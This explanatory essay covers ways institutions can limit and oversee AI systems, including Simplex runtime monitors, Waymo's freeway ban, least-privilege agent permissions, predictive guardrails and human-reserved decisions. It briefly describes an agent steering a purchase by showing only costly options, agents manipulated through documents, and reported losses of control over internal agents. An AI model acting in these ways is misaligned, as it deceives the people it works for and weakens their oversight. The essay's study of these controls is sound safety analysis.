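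Costs can build up in the same way. If cancelling a booking costs $20, one mistaken booking by an agent does little harm, but cancelling 5,000 of them would cost $100,000. A limit on the total cost of undoing the agent's actions would catch this, much as a broker's daily limit catches a long run of small orders.

An institution can also lose its old system gradually. Suppose our lender has ten loan officers and doesn't replace the one who leaves each year. It could reverse any of these decisions by hiring one person. After eight years it has two officers left, who have no time to train anyone, and nobody ever decided to make the new system permanent. To prevent this, the lender could set a minimum number of trained staff in advance and require senior approval to go below it.

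### When waiting does the damage

Waiting can have permanent effects too. In the OECD's example of climate change, governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but if they wait for better science, the damage from warming may be impossible to reverse.

Courts face the same problem with bail. If New York could jail far fewer people with no increase in crime, as the bail study's simulation suggests, then every year spent checking the model would keep thousands of people in jail needlessly. They can't get that time back, and neither can someone the model wrongly jails. A cautious court might reasonably want the checks anyway, because the simulation could be wrong, but it should count the extra time people spend in jail as a harm of the delay.

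In the lender's example, when the system had a 60% chance of being good, waiting was worth 36 more than permanent adoption. If a year's delay did lasting harm worth more than 36, permanent adoption would be better than waiting. Adopting the system with a way to withdraw it would still be better than either, so an institution in this position should first see whether it can make a trial reversible.

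## Keeping a capable system and narrowing its authority

An institution that can't undo a system's mistakes can still keep the system away from situations in which a mistake would be serious. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design called Simplex. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine most of the time. A simple, verified controller takes over when the complex one is about to put the machine in a state from which the simple one couldn't recover. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, says the combination has the safety of the simple algorithm and the features of the complex one.

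*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The plane's normal flight software was new and complex, while its backup used methods developed for the older 747, which pilots had relied on for over 25 years. The new software should fly the plane only in conditions that the backup could also handle.

The same idea can protect people from their own failures. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter over Arizona, and the plane fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, and the plane recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the system always uses this one manoeuvre.

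### The switching rule

A Simplex system repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the machine's state one step later if it follows that command.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety limit, from recoverable states, in which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

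Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can take 5 metres per second off its speed every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

*stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking rate)*

This comes to 40 metres. The monitor adds a one-metre margin and checks ten times a second, so the car moves 2 metres between checks. The complex controller's command would keep the car at the same speed.

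| Distance to the wall now | Distance at the next check | Distance needed | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 44 m | 41 m | Continue |
| 44 m | 42 m | 41 m | Continue |
| 42 m | 40 m | 41 m | Brake |

The car starts braking 42 metres from the wall and stops 2 metres short of it. The complex controller could be a person or a neural network, because the monitor checks only where each command would lead. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore replace the complex controller without repeating the safety proof.

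### What the design needs

The guarantee depends on knowing which states are recoverable. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, the same car hits the wall at 8 metres per second, because the monitor used the wrong stopping distance. A larger margin would help, but it would also make the car brake needlessly on dry days.

For a complicated machine, engineers may be able to prove safety for only a small part of the recoverable region, so the backup takes over too early. The computer can instead simulate the recovery manoeuvre while the machine runs, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to errors. This is still a research problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers describe the recoverable region limits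 how good the switching rule can be.

The monitor also has to be fast. If it reacted half a second late, the car would start braking at 32 metres and hit the wall at about 9 metres per second. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the simple controller work correctly in every cycle, because the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Sha also requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple software.

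Even a backup that works can interfere too often. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore measured when pilots would pull up themselves, and aimed for the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid a collision.

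### Lending and office work

Our lender could treat its scorecard as the simple controller and switch to it when losses from the opaque model approached $5 million, the most it can afford, but those losses may appear too late. Suppose a fault makes the model lend $500,000 a week to people who will never repay, and a loan counts as a default after 13 weeks. When the first default appears, the lender can stop making these loans by switching to the scorecard, but it has already lent $6.5 million that it won't get back.

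The lender needs a measure it can see immediately, such as how much the model has lent to people the scorecard would refuse. If the lender limits these loans to $300,000 a week, it can lose at most $3.9 million on them before the first defaults appear. The limit would also block some good loans that only the opaque model can find.

Office work is even harder to safeguard. An AI agent that answers customers' letters has no measurement comparable to the distance to a wall, and nobody can list every situation in which a careless promise could still be put right. Stopping an agent may also be unsafe. If a monitor halts one halfway through payroll, half the staff go unpaid.

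Some office tasks do suit the design, as Sha shows with an example about sorting a list. A slow, verified sorting program backs up a fast, unverified one. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items without adding, deleting or changing any, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program makes a mistake or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. An agent that matches payments to invoices could work in a similar way, but no quick test can show whether an agent was right to forgive someone's late fee.

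### Where a driverless car may drive

When nobody can calculate a recoverable region, an institution can instead limit a system to places and conditions in which it seems to work well. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

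On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company kept its city service, which provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo stresses that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

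The DMV first tried narrower restrictions after similar incidents in May, and Waymo made corrections, but its cars kept entering construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The freeway ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. A car needs only a map to obey this ban, whereas a rule against entering construction zones requires it to recognise them, which these cars had failed to do.

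When a car's software can't handle a situation, a simple fallback is to stop and wait for help. This is often possible on a quiet street, but a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash. City streets have construction zones too, so the ban leaves some of the risk in place, but at lower speeds.

### What the freeway ban costs

Restricting a driverless car can cause injuries if passengers switch to more dangerous drivers. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over roughly 270 million miles, a reduction of 82%. That is about 3.1 fewer crashes per million miles. Assuming the average city ride is five miles long, stopping the city service would move 2.5 million miles a week to human drivers and cause about eight extra injury crashes a week.

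The freeway ban probably does less harm per mile, because freeways have no junctions or pedestrians and so fewer crashes to prevent. If human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles and Waymo's cars would have 82% fewer, every million miles that the ban moved to human drivers would cause 0.82 extra injury crashes. The ban would be worthwhile if it prevented more harm than that, which is plausible because one car driving into a road crew could injure several people. Some passengers will also stay with Waymo and take city streets. At Waymo's rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, they would still be safer than with a human driver on the freeway, unless the city route was more than about 40% longer.

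The 82% figure may not apply to freeways, since an earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared the cars with human drivers on surface streets. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes limits to the comparison, including lower-speed roads and many miles without passengers. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, says Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so past results may be a poor guide to current performance.

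The DMV's decision is compatible with Waymo's low crash rate, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still share a fault that sends three of its cars into the same closure. Keeping the city service while banning freeway driving seems reasonable on this evidence, since it retains most of the measured benefit and keeps the cars off the roads where the DMV had seen the fault recur.

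### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

AI agents also have operating domains, bounded by permissions rather than roads. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, distinguishes a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy corresponds roughly to delegated authority, generality to the range of the system's capabilities, and intelligence to their level.

A chess program plays better than any person but can do nothing else, so it is intelligent without being general. A chatbot that can discuss anything but only answers questions is general but has little autonomy. An institution worried about a system that is highly intelligent, general and autonomous can therefore reduce whichever of the three it needs least. Our lender needs accurate predictions about loans, so it would lose little by using a model that can't write software, or by requiring an officer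 to approve each loan above a certain size.

### Giving an agent only the access it needs

Suppose our lender uses an agent to tell borrowers how much they still owe. The easiest set-up gives it an employee's account, which can read and change all 100,000 customer files. The agent only needs to read the file of the borrower it is talking to. If its access were limited to that, someone who tricked the agent could get only one file at a time and couldn't change any.

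The lender can measure the extra work that the restriction creates. If 50 borrowers a day ask the agent to correct an address and each correction takes an employee three minutes, the corrections take two and a half hours a day. The lender might then decide to let the agent change addresses but not bank details.

An employee's access is a poor guide to how much access an agent should have. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that organisations can delegate to people partly because they can question and punish someone who approves a bad change. People also tend to admit when they don't know something, and they work at a speed that reviewers can match. No one is responsible for an agent's actions unless its owner assigns that responsibility to someone. An agent may also sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong, and outsiders can influence it through the documents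 it reads.

Narrowing each agent's permissions may not be enough when several agents work together. If one agent can read customer files, another can send emails, and the two can exchange messages, together they can leak a file. The Singapore Consensus treats managing groups of agents as an area of ongoing research, while some of its other principles already have well-established tools.

### Separating advice from execution

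An institution can also let an agent recommend an action and leave a person or another program to carry it out. The agent then can't spend money or send messages by itself, but it may still largely determine what happens.

Suppose our lender asks an agent to find a new supplier of office computers. Five suppliers offer suitable machines, for $40,000, $45,000, $52,000, $55,000 and $60,000. The agent shows the manager only the three most expensive offers, each with a persuasive description, and the manager picks the cheapest of those, at $52,000. The agent has followed every rule about spending, and the manager has made the final decision, but the lender has paid $12,000 more than it needed to.

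de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this ability to shape the options "selection power". They work at the bank Santander, and they propose letting an agent think freely while restricting how it selects options as well as how it acts. In their design, a separate process generates the candidates, some of the selection is random, and doing nothing is always a possible outcome. In simulated financial cases, this prevented the agent from fixing the result in advance, but some options still came up more often than others.

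When buying the computers, the lender could get quotes directly from suppliers and use the agent only to compare them. This is harder for tasks such as research or legal strategy, where finding the options is most of the work. For those tasks, the lender could ask a second agent for its own list, though two agents built on the same model might leave out the same options.

### AI that predicts but does not act

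The most ambitious version of this separation would remove the AI's goals as well as its access. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect the uncertainty. People could use it for scientific research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

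As a guardrail, it would resemble the monitor in Simplex but would rely on learned predictions instead of a verified calculation. It would also need to add up risks across actions. If it allowed every action with less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, an agent that took 20,000 actions a day could still cause harm up to twice a day on average.

One objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would most likely achieve a goal, take that action, and ask again. The whole arrangement would behave like a system with a goal, even though the predictor has none. Preventing this would require controlling who uses the predictor and what they connect it to, which is again a problem of permissions.

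Predictions can also affect outcomes. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Several different forecasts could each be self-fulfilling, and the system couldn't choose among them by accuracy alone.

It is also uncertain whether anyone can build such a system. Calculating accurate probabilities across a huge number of possible theories is very difficult, so any practical version would be an approximation. Its builders would also have to show that training hadn't given it hidden aims. Even if they succeeded, a company that wants software written or customers served might prefer an ordinary agent that does the work itself. The proposal seems most useful where people need only a prediction, as in much of science, or where an independent check on an agent is worth paying for.

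### Reserving decisions for people

A company can let agents do most of its work and still reserve specific decisions for people. Pistillo and colleagues find that AI companies have delegated decisions to agents much less than other work, though they also report that people review little of what the agents do. Agents write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and tools, and the company estimates that they led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Senior people still make the most consequential choices.

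Pistillo and colleagues' examples of such choices include whether to start an expensive training run, release a model or weaken the oversight of agents. These are good decisions to reserve because a mistake could be severe and they are few enough that an executive can spend days on each.

A decision reserved for people still depends on information that agents may control. Suppose agents run the safety tests on a new model, summarise the results and recommend a release date. An executive who reads only the summary has the same problem as the manager choosing computers. The company would need some people to run their own tests, or at least to read a random sample of the original results.

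### Pressure to loosen the limits

The more work agents do, the more each remaining human step slows a company down. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each takes a person one day or an agent a tenth of a day. Handing the first step to an agent cuts the total from 10 days to 9.1, which makes the project about 10% faster. Once agents do nine of the steps, handing over the last one, which may well be the safety review, cuts the total from 1.9 days to one, which makes the project 90% faster.

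This delay is already noticeable at Anthropic, which reports that sessions with its model Claude consist of around 80% waiting for human input. If that figure describes time, removing the waiting would make the sessions five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues add that AI companies expect an early lead to grow once their models help build the next ones, so a company that waits for its reviewers may fear falling behind permanently. The companies expect agents to be able to develop their successors without people in 2027 or 2028.

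Companies have also set most of these limits themselves. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI, but Bengio and colleagues found that most such measures were still voluntary. A company that keeps a voluntary limit accepts a disadvantage that its competitors can avoid. The American rule on trading orders largely avoided this problem by requiring all brokers to check their orders, so none could gain speed by dropping the checks.

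Pistillo and colleagues propose that, as a more modest first step, companies regularly tell the US government how much review and decision-making they have handed to agents. Reporting wouldn't stop a company from removing a human step, but officials would know about it in time to respond.

Restrictions can also fail while a company is trying to maintain them. Pistillo and colleagues describe a series of incidents in 2026, involving all the leading AI companies, in which people lost control of agents used inside the companies, though the loss could still be contained. An institution should therefore test its restrictions as carefully as it tests the agent, and limit the damage the agent could do if a restriction failed.

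### Removing a dangerous ability

Permissions protect people only while the system's operator enforces them. Some companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's restrictions. The company can't withdraw those copies, so its main option is to make the model worse at dangerous tasks before release, which means giving up some capability.

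The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it later made public. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which the company wanted to keep.

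The reduction could matter more in a long attack. If an attack needed ten tasks in a row to succeed, and each succeeded as often as the test tasks did, the chance of completing it would fall from 37% to 12%. This estimate probably overstates the benefit, because attackers can often retry failed tasks, and the tasks within an attack may tend to be all easy or all hard.

The Singapore Consensus describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a public model after release. Filtering may work better for dangerous knowledge that a model couldn't easily infer from its general skills. The Consensus also calls for tests of what a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm, which ordinary test scores don't measure.

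Removing knowledge from a model also takes it away from people who would use it well, such as a hospital's security staff looking for weaknesses in their own network. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can instead leave the knowledge in, give access only to users it has checked, and withdraw that access if someone misuses it.
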